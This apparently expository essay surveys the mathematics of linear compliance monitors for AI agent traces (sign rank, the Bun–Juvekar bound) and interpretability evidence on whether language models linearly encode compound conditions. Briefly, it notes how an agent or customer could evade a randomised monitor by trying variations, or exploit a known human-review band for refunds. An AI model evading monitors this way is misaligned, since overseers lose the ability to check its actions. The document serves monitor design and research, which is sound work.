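Parity has the highest threshold degree possible. Suppose each of n tools flips the same maintenance switch, an agent uses each tool at most once, and the rule is that the switch must end where it started. A trace complies if it used an even number of the tools. Minsky and Papert proved that this rule has threshold degree n. For any polynomial of degree below n, consider the sum of its values on all inputs with an even number of ones, minus the sum of its values on all the others. Each product in the polynomial leaves out at least one atom. Flipping that atom doesn't change the product but does change its sign in the total, so the product's contributions cancel and the total is 0. A polynomial that was positive on compliant inputs and negative on the rest would have a positive total, so it must have degree at least n. For n = 2 this is the equal-sums proof for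 "if and only if".

These bounds apply only to products of the given atoms. A developer who knows that the switch matters can add one feature for its final position, which makes parity linear.

### Two halfspaces joined by "and"

The conjunction of two linear rules can have a very high threshold degree. *The Intersection of Two Halfspaces Has High Threshold Degree* (Sherstov, 2009) starts from a construction by Beigel, Reingold and Spielman. Let f and g be the verdicts on two rules, each +1 if the trace obeys the rule and −1 if it doesn't. Then f + g − 1 equals 1 if the trace obeys both, and −1 or −3 otherwise. Its sign stays correct if f and g are replaced by approximations whose largest errors add up to less than 1. Ratios of polynomials approximate verdicts well, and multiplying the expression by the squares of their denominators turns it into a polynomial with the same sign. If the ratios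 have degree d, the polynomial has degree at most 4d.

Sherstov proved that a polynomial that mixes the atoms of the two rules cannot do much better than the simple construction. If the rules concern separate atoms and some polynomial of degree d represents the verdict on both together, then some fractions of degree 4d approximate the two verdicts well enough for the simple construction. One can therefore study each rule on its own.

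The threshold degree depends heavily on the weights. For two majority rules, such as "most of the reviewers approve and most of the regional managers approve", it grows only as the logarithm of the number of atoms. For two points systems in which many facts count for or against the agent, with weights 2, 4, 8 and so on, it grows as the square root of that number. Sherstov later found halfspaces for which it grows in proportion to the number of atoms, as it does for parity.

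### Sign rank

A lower bound on threshold degree doesn't rule out a compact representation that uses other kinds of features. *Sign rank*, which learning theorists call dimension complexity, allows features of any kind. It is the smallest number of features, counting the constant, that can be shared across a family of rule sets and make each one a halfspace.

Suppose there are four export tools, each trace uses exactly one of them, and each of four shops forbids a different one.

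| | Tool 1 | Tool 2 | Tool 3 | Tool 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shop A | − | + | + | + |
| Shop B | + | − | + | + |
| Shop C | + | + | − | + |
| Shop D | + | + | + | − |

The rows of the matrix are rule sets, the columns are traces, and a plus means that the trace complies with the rule set. The sign rank is the lowest rank the matrix can have when each plus is replaced with a positive number and each minus with a negative number. This matches the definition in terms of features, because a matrix has rank at most r exactly when each entry is the inner product of a vector of r weights for its row and a vector of r features for its column.

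Three features are enough, one fewer than giving each tool its own. If we place the four traces around a circle and use their two coordinates and a constant as features, then for each trace there is a line that separates it from the other three. The same construction handles a thousand shops and a thousand tools with three features. Alon, Moran and Yehudayoff (2016), in *Sign rank versus VC dimension*, give 3 as the exact sign rank of this kind of matrix for four or more traces. Two features fail because each trace would be an arrow in the plane and each boundary a line through the origin. Shop A's line would have the arrows for tools 2, 3 and 4 on the same side, so one of them, say 3, would lie between the other two. Any line with 2 and 4 on its compliant side would then have 3 there as well, so Shop C could not forbid tool 3 while allowing 2 and 4.

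A learner may need few examples to identify a shop's rules even when no small map makes all the shops' rules linear. The *VC dimension* of a family of rule sets is the largest number of traces on which the rule sets produce every possible combination of verdicts. It determines roughly how many labelled examples a learner needs. If the VC dimension is 1, the sign rank is at most 3. But Alon and colleagues proved that with N rule sets, N traces and a VC dimension of only 2, the sign rank can be as high as √N, up to a logarithmic factor.

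Policies with a few layers of "and" and "or" can have a very large sign rank. Suppose n bits describe the rule set, n bits describe the trace, and a circuit of polynomial size and fixed depth computes the verdict. Razborov and Sherstov constructed a circuit of depth 3 for which every shared map needs at least 2^(c·n^(1/3)) features, for some constant c > 0. Sherstov and Wu raised this bound to 2^(c√n) at the same depth. With more layers, they brought the exponent to n^(1−ε) for any ε > 0, up to a constant factor. This is close to the maximum, since 2ⁿ features, one for each trace, are always enough. Checking such a policy takes very little compute, so the difficulty comes entirely from making the boundary linear for every rule set at once.

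### The theorem of Bun and Juvekar

These circuits are artificial, but *UPPcc is Not Closed Under Intersection* (Bun and Juvekar, October 2026) showed that two linear rules are enough for an exponential lower bound. Suppose a trace consists of two lists of d whole numbers, perhaps one about the payment and one about data handling. Each shop chooses d whole-number weights for each list, and a trace complies if both weighted sums are at least 0. With only one rule, the d numbers and a constant would serve every shop, for a total of d + 1 features. With both rules, every shared map needs at least 2^(cd) features for some constant c > 0 (written 2^Ω(d)).

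The weights and the numbers in the traces must be able to reach about 2^(Cd), for another constant C, so each takes a number of bits proportional to d. Written in binary, a trace has n bits, with n proportional to d². The bound for pairs of halfspaces on n yes-or-no atoms is therefore 2^Ω(√n). The largest increase known before this was much smaller. In *Sign-Rank Can Increase Under Intersection*, Bun, Mande and Thaler (2019) had proved that pairs of majority rules on n atoms need about n^(log n) features, up to a constant factor in the exponent.

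The paper's title comes from the study of communication. Suppose one person knows the rules and another knows the trace. The number of bits they must exchange to guess the verdict with better than even odds is, up to a constant, the logarithm of the sign rank. Halstenberg and Reischuk asked in 1988 whether problems that need few bits in this sense still need few when joined by "and". Bun and Juvekar asked GPT-6 Astra for ideas on improving the 2019 result, and the model produced a complete proof of a bound of 2^Ω(n^(1/4)). They simplified and strengthened it with further help from the model.

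The proof uses a method that Forster introduced in 2002. It represents each rule set and each trace by a vector of length 1, so that their inner product is positive if the trace complies and negative if it breaks the rules. The absolute value of the inner product is then the distance from the trace to the rule set's hyperplane. Forster showed that if r features suffice, one can choose the vectors so that this distance, averaged over all traces, is at least 1/r for every rule set.

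Bindua, Hatami and colleagues (2026), in *Lower Bounds for Approximate Sign Rank*, state the geometric fact behind this. Any vectors in general position in r dimensions can be transformed by an invertible linear map T and rescaled to length 1 so that they spread evenly in all directions, meaning that their squared inner product with any unit vector averages exactly 1/r. Applying the inverse transpose of T to the weight vectors preserves the sign of every inner product, so every trace is classified as before. Since a number between −1 and 1 is at least as large in absolute value as its square, the average distance from the boundary is at least 1/r. To prove that a family needs many features, it is therefore enough to prove that this average distance is tiny in every representation.

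Forster applied the method to parity rules. Each of the 2ⁿ subsets of n atoms has a rule requiring an even number of its atoms to equal 1. Any map that makes all these rules linear needs at least √(2ⁿ) features, or 1,024 for 20 atoms.

**Averaging over the sphere.** Bun and Juvekar first replaced the whole numbers with points on the unit sphere in d dimensions. A rule set is then a pair of points (x₁, x₂), a trace is a pair (y₁, y₂), and the two scores are the inner products s₁ = ⟨x₁, y₁⟩ and s₂ = ⟨x₂, y₂⟩. Suppose some representation makes the boundary linear. Let H(s₁, s₂) be the average inner product of the vectors representing a rule set and a trace, taken over all combinations with scores s₁ and s₂. These combinations all have the same verdict, so their inner products all have the same sign. H is therefore positive when both scores are positive and negative when either is negative. Because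 the inner products in each average share a sign, the average size of H equals the average distance that Forster's method requires.

The representation may change abruptly, but averaging makes H smooth. Bun and Juvekar proved that H has derivatives up to order about d/2 and that these derivatives aren't too large near the origin. When both scores are between −1/16 and 1/16, a polynomial of degree D approximates H to within 2^−(D+1), for any D up to roughly d/2.

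H has to be positive in the upper right quadrant and negative in the other three, and no polynomial has this pattern of signs. Suppose a polynomial p did. Close to the origin, the terms of lowest degree outweigh the rest, so their sum must have the right sign wherever it isn't zero. Let k be their degree, and replace (s₁, s₂) with (−s₁, −s₂).

- If k is even, the lowest-degree part keeps its value. But this swaps the upper right and lower left quadrants, which need opposite signs.
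- If k is odd, the lowest-degree part changes sign. But this swaps the upper left and lower right quadrants, which both need to be negative.

H isn't a polynomial, so this proves only that the approximating polynomial is zero, not that H cannot exist. Otherwise, the polynomial's lowest-degree terms would give H the wrong sign somewhere near the origin. H is therefore no larger than the approximation error, which is exponentially small in d. In high dimensions, two random points on the sphere are almost always nearly perpendicular, so almost all pairs of scores fall in this small region near the origin. The average distance is therefore at most 2^(−cd), and by Forster's method the representation has at least 2^(cd) features.

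Returning to whole numbers means rounding points on the sphere to a grid, which can flip the verdict when a score is very close to 0. Bun and Juvekar therefore had to prove a stronger version that excludes the strips where either score is within 2^(−Cd) of 0, so the representation may give any verdict there. A polynomial of moderate degree can now have the right signs outside these strips, but they showed that the low-degree terms must still be tiny, which is enough to bound H. The grid has to be exponentially fine because the strips are exponentially thin.

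The bound on the average distance holds in any number of dimensions, so using a kernel does not avoid the problem. A kernel with infinitely many features can separate every pair of rules in the family, but for some pairs the margin will be exponentially small. For those pairs, the guarantee that relates the number of training traces to the margin is useless.

### What the theorem rules out

Suppose a company fixes its features and then lets each shop choose any two scoring rules, both of which must hold. To express each shop's policy exactly as a single hyperplane, the company needs a number of features at least exponential in d. This applies to hand-built features, kernels and the activations of a frozen neural network. The theorem doesn't specify the constant c, so it doesn't give an actual number of features for, say, d = 20.

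This view is consistent with the violation count, which works for any number of rules, because that construction starts from known rules. If a shop names its two scoring rules in advance, two violation indicators are enough. Covering every rule a shop might choose this way would take a separate indicator for each possible list of weights, and there are (2M + 1)^d such lists if the weights are integers from −M to M.

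For if-then rules, the violation count also works when the rules aren't known in advance, because each rule's indicator is an exact weighted sum of features that all the rules share. In Bun and Juvekar's family, the d numbers and the constant give only a score with the right sign for each rule, so when the scores are added, a surplus on one rule can offset a violation of the other.

The theorem also limits exact indicators for individual linear rules. If r features could express the violation indicator of every such rule exactly, then 2r + 1 features would serve every pair of rules, with r for each part of the trace and one constant, so r must be exponential in d. Whether a compact shared map exists therefore depends much less on the number of rules than on whether the features express each rule's violation indicator exactly or only through the sign of a score.

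The theorem also assumes that the features depend only on the trace, so the lower bound doesn't apply to a language model that takes both the shop's policy and the trace as input. The model's activations can depend on both, and a single coordinate could encode the verdict for every shop.

### Allowing errors

One natural reply is that a monitor doesn't need to be right about every conceivable trace. *On Reductions and Representations of Learning Problems in Euclidean Spaces* (Chornomaz, Moran and Waknine, 2024) defines an *approximate sign rank* for this weaker requirement. The features are still fixed in advance, but the hyperplane may depend on how often each trace occurs and may misclassify a fraction ε of them.

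With ε = 1/3, the exponential bound disappears. Bun and Juvekar, adapting an argument by Chornomaz and colleagues, showed that 2d + 1 features are enough for the same family, namely the 2d numbers in the trace and a constant. Consider three possible monitors:

- Check only the first rule.
- Check only the second rule.
- Reject every trace.

Each of the three is a hyperplane in these features, and at least two are right about any trace. If the trace complies, the first two are right. If it doesn't, the third is right, and so is the check for a rule that the trace breaks. Their accuracies therefore add up to at least 2 for any mix of traces, so at least one of them is right at least two-thirds of the time.

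This is nearly worthless as a compliance monitor, because it either ignores one of the rules completely or stops the agent every time. If fewer than a third of traces break the rules, a monitor that approves everything also has an error below 1/3. Bindua and colleagues show that two features are enough for any family if the permitted error is close enough to 1/2, so a low approximate sign rank means little unless the error is small. For an error of 1%, a general bound by Chornomaz and colleagues requires at least 99 features whenever the exact sign rank is at least 99. That is far from exponential, but the construction with 2d + 1 features doesn't show how to get the error below 1/3.

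Bindua and colleagues give an equivalent definition in which the monitor picks a hyperplane at random and must classify each trace correctly with probability at least 1 − ε. This definition is more useful because it allows a majority vote over repeated draws. If there are N possible traces, a number of hyperplanes proportional to log N is enough for the majority to classify all of them correctly, but a vote among several hyperplanes is no longer a single linear boundary. For the three monitors above, one vote each is enough, because the majority approves a trace exactly when the trace obeys both rules.

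How much the tolerance helps depends on the family. For parity rules on n atoms, Bindua and colleagues proved that allowing any fixed error below 1/2 reduces the number of features needed from at least 2^(n/2) to at most n^(C√n), where C depends on the error. For most families, the tolerance hardly helps. A table of N rule sets and N traces filled in at random almost certainly has an approximate sign rank of at least N/(log N)², up to a constant factor.

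Kamath, Montasser and Srebro (2020), in *Approximate is Good Enough*, also let the map be random. Their *probabilistic dimension complexity* is the number of features needed for the best hyperplane under a randomly drawn map to have an expected error of at most ε, for any rule set and any distribution of traces. They argue that this is the right measure of what linear methods can learn, because a small value is both necessary and sufficient for such learning, whereas a small exact dimension is only sufficient.

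Their main example is a decision list, which resembles a policy with ranked exceptions. Each check in the list asks whether several facts all hold, and no fact appears in more than one check. For some family of such lists on n atoms, an exact shared map needs 2^Ω(n^(1/4)) features, but a random map with error ε needs at most about n⁴/ε. The error can be made small because halving it only doubles the number of features. The gap can be wider if the developer knows the distribution of traces in advance. For one family with 2ⁿ rule sets, a number of features proportional to 1/ε² then suffices for any n, while an exact map needs 2^Ω(n).

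The guarantee covers traces whose distribution doesn't depend on the map that was drawn, so a monitor that relies on it would suit a shop that wants to estimate how often its agents break the rules in ordinary use. It is much weaker protection against an agent, or a customer manipulating one, that can try many variations and keep those the monitor fails to flag. Drawing a new map for each check would make such evasion harder, but the shop would then no longer have one fixed boundary.

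### Keeping traces away from the threshold

The other main reply allows no errors but excludes borderline cases. If the weights and traces are scaled so that every score lies between −1 and 1, and no score is closer to 0 than some margin η, then a polynomial of low degree can separate obeying the rules from breaking them, which no polynomial can do on the whole square.

Take the fraction r(s) = 2s/(1 + s²), which pushes scores away from 0 and towards 1 or −1. If η = 0.3, then r(s) is at least 0.55 when the trace obeys the rule and at most −0.55 when it doesn't. So r(s₁) + r(s₂) is at least 1.1 if the trace obeys both rules and at most 0.45 otherwise, and a threshold of 1 separates the cases. Multiplying by the denominators gives the condition

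2s₁(1 + s₂²) + 2s₂(1 + s₁²) > (1 + s₁²)(1 + s₂²).

Each score appears only up to its square. If each part of the trace has 20 numbers, each part gives 231 products of up to two numbers, counting the constant. Multiplying each product from one part by each product from the other gives 231² = 53,361 features. The same features work for every pair of scoring rules with this margin, whatever the weights.

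Applying the fraction repeatedly handles smaller margins, but its degree doubles each time. In 1964 Newman found better fractions, whose degree needs to grow only with the logarithm of 1/η. Bun and Juvekar use them to show that a polynomial of degree D suffices for k rules, where D is at most proportional to k² · log(1/η). The number of features is at most the binomial coefficient (kd + D choose D). This is polynomial in d when the margin and number of rules are fixed, but the k² in the degree makes it large for long policies.

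When the weights and the numbers in the traces are whole numbers, unequal scores differ by at least 1, so shifting the threshold by 1/2 creates a margin. If those numbers also stay within a fixed limit, the same bound gives a degree that grows as log d, and about d^(log d) features suffice, up to a constant factor in the exponent. This is more than polynomial but far less than exponential. The exponential lower bound needs weights that range over exponentially many values, and few written policies contain such weights.

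Limits on amounts of money are harder to handle because the margin can be tiny compared with the range of possible amounts. If refunds above £500 are forbidden, a refund of £500.01 breaks the rule and one of £499.99 doesn't. A developer could create a wider margin by sending refunds between £450 and £550 to a person and letting the monitor judge the rest. The linear boundary would then be exact on the traces it judges, and the amount of human review would depend on how many refunds fall in that range. An agent that learned the range could deliberately issue refunds within it, but a person would then review them.

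A wide margin for the whole rule set, rather than for each rule, also limits the number of dimensions needed. If some representation, however large, separates every rule set in a family with margin γ, then a random projection preserves all the verdicts in a number of dimensions proportional to (1/γ²) · log(RT), where R is the number of rule sets and T the number of traces. For a margin of 0.1, a million rule sets and a million traces, this is a constant times 2,800. Kamath, Montasser and Srebro note that this bound is useless when there are infinitely many traces, but that a random map with a small permitted error avoids the problem.

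### Learning the rules without a linear map

A family with large sign rank can still be easier to learn by methods that don't look for a single hyperplane. In *Learning Functions of Halfspaces*, Alman, Patel and Servedio (2026) gave an algorithm that learns any pair of linear rules in n dimensions from labelled examples, in time about 2^√n up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. No previously known algorithm took substantially fewer than 2ⁿ steps for arbitrary distributions. A search for one hyperplane under an exact shared map could not be this fast, because Bun and Juvekar's theorem implies that writing down the features alone would take 2^Ω(n) steps.

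The algorithm tries random directions until it finds a region where nearly all examples obey one of the two rules or nearly all break it. If nearly all obey it, the labels in the region depend almost entirely on the other rule, which the algorithm can learn as an ordinary halfspace. If nearly all break it, the right label there is almost always "violation". The algorithm combines many of these partial classifiers into an accurate one.

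The task is hard because a label of "violation" doesn't show which rule the trace broke. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. A shop can often avoid it by having its reviewers record a separate verdict for each rule. The learner then solves two ordinary halfspace problems, which linear programming can do in polynomial time, and the monitor can check the two results separately.

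## The view that trained language models already represent compound conditions linearly

Bun and Juvekar's lower bound applies to a single map that must work for every pair of scoring rules. A trained language model's activations may still have a linear boundary for one particular rule set, such as the shop's two conditional refund rules. That depends on whether the model learned to compute the right combinations of facts while learning to predict text. There is some evidence that models compute many more combinations than they seem to need.

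### Directions for single concepts

The view starts from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models store concepts as directions. Researchers have defined this hypothesis in several ways. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) includes a version about differences between vectors, where "men" minus "women" roughly equals "king" minus "queen". It also includes a version about probes, where the log-odds that the output is in French are a linear function of the activations. Under Park and colleagues' definition for yes-or-no attributes, restated in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026), moving the activation vector along an attribute's direction makes that attribute more probable.

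All of these concern one concept at a time. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2025) describes a stronger hypothesis, in which every feature lies along a line and the activation vector is the sum of the few active features. As with the refund atoms, a linear boundary can then pick out "A and B" or "A or B", but not "A XOR B". For XOR, the best linear classifier gets three of the four combinations right, which is 75% accuracy if they are equally common.

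The refund rules need the same missing ingredient. Their violation count was e − en + l − la, so a linear boundary needs the products en and la, and a readable XOR would supply them, because en = (e + n − (e ⊕ n))/2, where ⊕ stands for XOR. Writing x for e ⊕ n and y for l ⊕ a, a trace obeys both rules exactly when

e − n + x + l − a + y < 1.

The left side is 0 for a compliant trace and rises by 2 for each broken rule. So if language models make the XOR of any two facts readable, a linear boundary can separate traces that obey both refund rules from traces that break either one.

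### Marks's experiments on XOR

In 2024 the interpretability researcher Sam Marks tested whether language models represent compound conditions linearly. The question arose from a Google DeepMind study of contrast-consistent search, a method that looks for a direction for truth without labelled examples. The team had appended "banana" to some questions and "shed" to others. According to Rohin Shah, who worked on the study, the method found a probe for the XOR of "ends in banana" and "the proposed answer is false". Marks doubted that a linear probe could do this. Shah replied that storing XORs is useful because, with separate directions for two features and their XOR, later layers can compute any yes-or-no function of the two features linearly. Shah guessed that this was common but did not claim that it held for every pair of features.

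Marks expected to refute even that. He took 1,500 statements such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada" and their 1,500 negations, and put "Alice:" in front of half the pairs and "Bob:" in front of the rest. Each text then had three features: whether it began with "Alice", whether it contained "not", and whether the statement was true. He ran the texts through LLaMA-2-13B, which Meta released in 2023, and saved the 5,120 activations of layer 14 at the final full stop. He trained logistic regression probes on 80% of the texts and tested them on the other 20%.

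In every case he checked, the probes for XORs had perfect or nearly perfect accuracy on the test texts. (High accuracy on the training texts would mean little, because with 2,400 vectors in 5,120 dimensions some hyperplane fits almost any labelling.) The most surprising case was the XOR of "begins with Alice" and "contains not", which has no obvious use in predicting text. A statement could be in the training texts and its negation in the test texts, or the reverse, which made this test harder because the two share a city and a name but have opposite XOR labels. A probe that had memorised cities would tend to get such test texts wrong.

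Marks varied the experiment in several ways:

- He subtracted the average activation of the negated texts from each negated text, and did the same for the others. Linear probes could then no longer detect "not", but they could still read its XOR with the name.
- He moved the names to the end of the text, and in another version used random text followed by "true" or "false" and "banana" or "shed". The XORs remained readable.
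- He shuffled the weights within each of the model's parameters, which destroys whatever the model has learned. Probes could still detect the name and the word "not", but for their XOR they did no better than 75%.

Others had less success. One researcher, using a different model and Amazon reviews, got over 90% accuracy on the name and on the review's sentiment but at most 75% on their XOR. These results were preliminary. Another researcher, using the tiny model Pythia-70m, got above 75% only at the last layer and at one point in training. LLaMA-2-13B is also far weaker than the models of late 2026, which may combine facts differently.

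Even if a layer represented the XOR of every pair of features linearly, it could not do so for XORs of arbitrarily many features. By Forster's bound for parity rules, a layer with 5,120 activations can make the XOR of every subset linearly separable for at most 24 independent features.

### Useful computation or by-product

A readable XOR does not require a model to compute XOR on purpose. Let h₀₀, h₁₀, h₀₁ and h₁₁ be the average activation vectors for the four combinations of A and B. If the model simply adds a direction for each feature, the four averages form a parallelogram and

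δ = h₁₁ − h₁₀ − h₀₁ + h₀₀

is zero. If instead δ points out of the plane of the two feature directions, the averages are the corners of a tetrahedron, and a plane can divide them in any way at all, including by XOR. Any interaction between the two features can therefore make the XOR readable, as long as δ is large enough compared with the noise. The rival explanations differ over where the interaction comes from.

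Shah suggests that models represent the interaction because it is useful. This is plausible for negation, because the XOR of "contains not" and "the statement is true" gives the truth of the statement without the "not". It's much less plausible for "Alice" and "not", unless the model computes many combinations early in case a later layer can use one of them.

Marks thought the most likely explanation was that models represent compound conditions as a by-product of other useful features. For example, a model might have a feature for Michael Jordan that responds when the first name is Michael and the last name is Jordan, and this feature represents the "and" of the two conditions. A model is unlikely to have such a feature for "Alice" and "not", but a probe could add up many features that are each weakly correlated with the combination. Marks wasn't satisfied with this explanation, because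 near-perfect accuracy would require either many such features or a few with very little noise. Another possibility is interference, where the same parts of the network write both A and B into the activations, and the presence of B may slightly change how they write A.

The shuffled model is evidence against the simplest explanation, that any large stack of non-linear layers mixes its inputs enough to make XORs readable. In a small simulation with ten random layers, another researcher found readable XORs only when the input contained many copies of each feature. Training therefore seems to matter, but the XOR was still a minor part of what the trained model represented. Marks ranked directions by how much the activations varied along them. "Not" appeared on the first direction and the name on the third, but their XOR became visible only from about the sixth.

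### When a probe follows the XOR

Marks worried that readable XORs would make ordinary probes unreliable. Suppose a developer trains a probe to detect A, "the agent exported data without a notice", using only traces with small refunds. Let B be "the refund is large". B is false throughout the training data, so A and A ⊕ B have the same value there, and the probe may learn either. On large refunds, A ⊕ B is the opposite of A, so a probe that learned A ⊕ B would give the wrong answer.

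The damage depends on how strongly the model represents A and A ⊕ B. Suppose changing A moves the activations a distance α along one direction, and changing A ⊕ B moves them a distance β along a perpendicular direction. A probe whose direction is the difference between the class averages gives each trace the score α²A + β²(A ⊕ B), with a threshold halfway between the training scores, at (α² + β²)/2. When B is true, the score is α² for traces with A and β² for traces without it.

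If α = β, both scores equal the threshold and the probe is useless on large refunds. If α = 2β, the scores are 4β² and β², which are on the correct sides of the 2.5β² threshold. The probe still works, but the gap between the classes has shrunk from 5β² to 3β². If β is larger than α, every verdict is wrong.

In Marks's data, a truth probe trained only on "Alice" statements worked well on "Bob" statements, which suggests that the XOR was much weaker than the feature. A probe trained on plain statements transferred less well to negated ones. Shah considered this an ordinary case of spurious correlation, because A and A ⊕ B are perfectly correlated in the training data. Marks agreed with the description but thought the problem was harder to fix than usual. A developer can vary the refund size once they think of it, but not everything that a model represents.

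### Computing many ANDs in one layer

Theorists have asked how many products of features one layer can provide. Features are in *superposition* when a layer stores more of them than it has neurons. They then interfere with one another, which is why linear decoders need more neurons than non-linear ones. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two rare features share a single dimension. A suitable non-linear decoder recovers both almost perfectly, while any linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

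In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) studied a layer that must make the AND of every pair of yes-or-no features readable. Its neurons are ReLUs, which output the weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The obvious solution gives each pair its own neuron, which computes ReLU(A + B − 1). For 1,000 features, that takes 499,500 neurons.

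In their construction, pairs of features share neurons. Each neuron takes a random subset of the features as input, counts how many are active and subtracts 1, so it outputs 0 unless at least two are active. A probe for "A and B" averages the outputs of all the neurons that take both as inputs. If both hold, each of these neurons outputs at least 1. If only one holds, a neuron's output is above 0 only when another feature in its subset is active, which is rare enough that the average stays close to 0.

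With d neurons and m features, at most s of them active at once, the error is at most about s²(log m)²/√d. For fixed s, the number of neurons used in the proof to keep the error below ε is proportional to (log m)⁸/ε². This number grows very slowly with m, but for 1,000 features (log m)⁸ alone is already about five million, ten times the number of pairs. The guarantee therefore requires fewer neurons than one per pair only when there are many more features.

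If the input features are in superposition, about √m/ε² neurons are enough for one layer of ANDs, up to logarithmic factors. Errors build up in a deep network, so Hänni and colleagues follow each layer of ANDs with one that reduces the errors. This requires a width of about m^(2/3).

These error bounds matter for rule sets because a violation count adds up many readings, along with their errors. For k if-then rules, the count uses k atoms and k products. If each reading is off by less than ε, the count is off by less than 2kε, so the threshold of 1/2 is safe when ε is at most 1/(4k). That limit is 1/8 for two rules and 1/40 for ten. Since the number of neurons grows as 1/ε², ten rules need 25 times as many neurons as two. Long traces also need more neurons, because more atoms are true at once. In the bound above, doubling s requires 16 times as many neurons for the same error.

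An accurate linear probe for each atom is also not enough. Hänni and colleagues proved that two features can both be linearly separable while their AND is not, even after another layer of neurons, because the gap between the classes can be arbitrarily small. The constructions need readings that are close to 0 or 1 on every input. Perfectly accurate probes for "export" and "notice" therefore don't show whether the model can combine the two features.

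Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved limits for networks that have to store their results compactly for later layers. To compute any given list of m′ pairwise ANDs, a network needs at least about √(m′ log m′) neurons, and they gave an error-free construction that uses about √m′ · log m′. If v inputs can be active at once, the number of neurons rises by a factor of about v · 2^v · log m, which exceeds 10,000 at v = 10 even without the logarithm. Their lower bound comes from counting how many different lists of pairs the network's parameters must be able to specify. It doesn't apply to a layer that makes every pair readable, because the weights of the reader, such as a compliance probe, then specify the pairs.

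Hänni and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights makes all the pairwise ANDs readable, and suggested this as an explanation for Marks's XORs. On this account, a probe can find a combination that the model never uses. Marks's result with a shuffled model seems to be evidence against this explanation, but it doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns one wide layer with clean, sparse inputs. The shuffled LLaMA had to carry the name through many random layers to the end of the text.

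Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a small network on the same task to see what it would learn. It had 100 inputs, of which three were active at a time, and 1,000 neurons for the 4,950 pairs. Nearly every neuron used only two weights, about 0.1 and −0.25, spread over the inputs with no visible pattern. For any pair of inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four groups according to the signs of their two weights. Ignoring the other inputs, the outputs are roughly these:

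| Active inputs | Both weights positive | Only first positive | Only second positive | Both negative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| First only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the outer columns, subtracting the inner ones and multiplying by 4 gives 1 when both inputs are active and 0 otherwise. The four groups respond differently enough that other weights give any other function of the two inputs, including XOR. So a network that learns to compute ANDs also makes XORs readable. Reading the XOR takes weights about 2.4 times as large overall as reading a single input, so a probe whose training penalises large weights will usually end up reading the single input. Newgas gives this as one reason probes often carry over to new data even though XORs are readable.

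The circuit depends on sparse inputs. When ten or more of the 100 inputs were active and there were no more neurons than inputs, the network often learned to output only 0.4 times the sum of the two inputs. That output doesn't help with the refund rules, since a sum of atoms was already available. An agent's trace may make dozens of atoms true at once, so these results are more encouraging for short episodes with few notable events.

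### Rules learned from examples

A shop might give the model labelled traces instead of written rules. *Compositional Representations of Logic in Large Language Models*, a 2025 Brown University thesis, tested a simple version of this. A small Llama 3.1 model received descriptions of objects by shape, colour and size, labelled according to a hidden rule such as "blue or a circle". It then had to label a new object and state the rule.

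If the model used one internal representation of the rule both to label objects and to state the rule, altering that representation should change the label and the stated rule together. The thesis tested this by copying activations between a normal run and one with reversed labels. For two rules, "not a circle" and "blue or a circle", some copied activations changed the label, but none of those also changed the stated rule. In other tests, the stated rule depended on things that should not have affected it. It changed about 80% of the time when the model got a different object to label, and about 90% of the time when the experimenter swapped the model's label before it stated the rule.

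These preliminary results come from one small model, with a single run of the copying experiment per rule. They suggest that a model's own account of which rule it has learned is a poor predictor of what a probe on its activations would find. Another aim of the thesis was to test whether a model handles "yellow XOR a circle" as one operation or builds it out of "and", "or" and "not", but it gives no results for that. The answer would be directly relevant to the refund rules, because a model that builds XOR from parts has to compute something like the missing products.

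### Features that form circles

Engels and colleagues challenge the claim that every feature lies along a line. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into statistically independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. To find such features, they trained *sparse autoencoders*, which rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. They then grouped similar directions. In the small model GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century were each arranged in order around a circle. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

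The larger models also use the circles. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?", and Llama 3 8B answered 29. On the equivalent questions about months, they got 125 and 143 of 144 right. Engels and colleagues then moved the activations to another day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of each activation with its average. In the early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer with activations from a question about the other day. Having the circles isn't enough to answer correctly, since GPT-2 has them too and got only 8 of the 49 weekday questions right.

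A yes-or-no verdict on a circular feature can still be linear. The seven days lie at the corners of a heptagon, and a straight line can separate any run of neighbouring days from the rest. The rules "no payments at the weekend" and "payments only on Tuesdays" are therefore linear. "Payments only on Monday, Wednesday or Friday" isn't, because forbidden days fall between the permitted ones. Of the 128 possible sets of permitted days, 44 have a linear boundary in the plane of the circle. The others need further dimensions, which a model may or may not have.

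The margin shrinks as more points are added to the circle. On a circle of radius 1, the best line separating one day from the other six is about 0.19 from the nearest points. The distance is about 0.07 for one month out of twelve and 0.001 for one year out of a hundred, so a probe for a single year would need activations with very little noise.

Engels and colleagues found few other circular features they could interpret, and it's unclear how many such features models have. Studies cited in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) suggest that refusal and truthfulness also take up several dimensions. As with weekdays, a hyperplane may still separate the two classes, depending on where they lie within the feature.

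Rules that compare two circular features are harder. Suppose the agent must pay on the day after the approval, and the activations represent the approval day on one circle and the payment day on another. Across the seven compliant combinations, one for each approval day, the points on each circle sum to zero. The same is true of the seven combinations in which the agent pays two days after the approval. Because the sums are equal, no hyperplane separates obeying this rule from breaking it, even though each day can be read from the activations on its own.

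Products of coordinates also solve the problem here. If θ and φ are the angles of the approval day and the payment day, then cos(φ − θ − 2π/7) equals 1 when the agent pays on the next day and is at most 0.62 otherwise. Expanding the cosine gives a weighted sum of four products, each multiplying a coordinate from the first circle by one from the second. If the activations contained those products, a threshold of 0.8 on the sum would separate next-day payments from all others.

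## The view that the boundary should be built from several linear pieces

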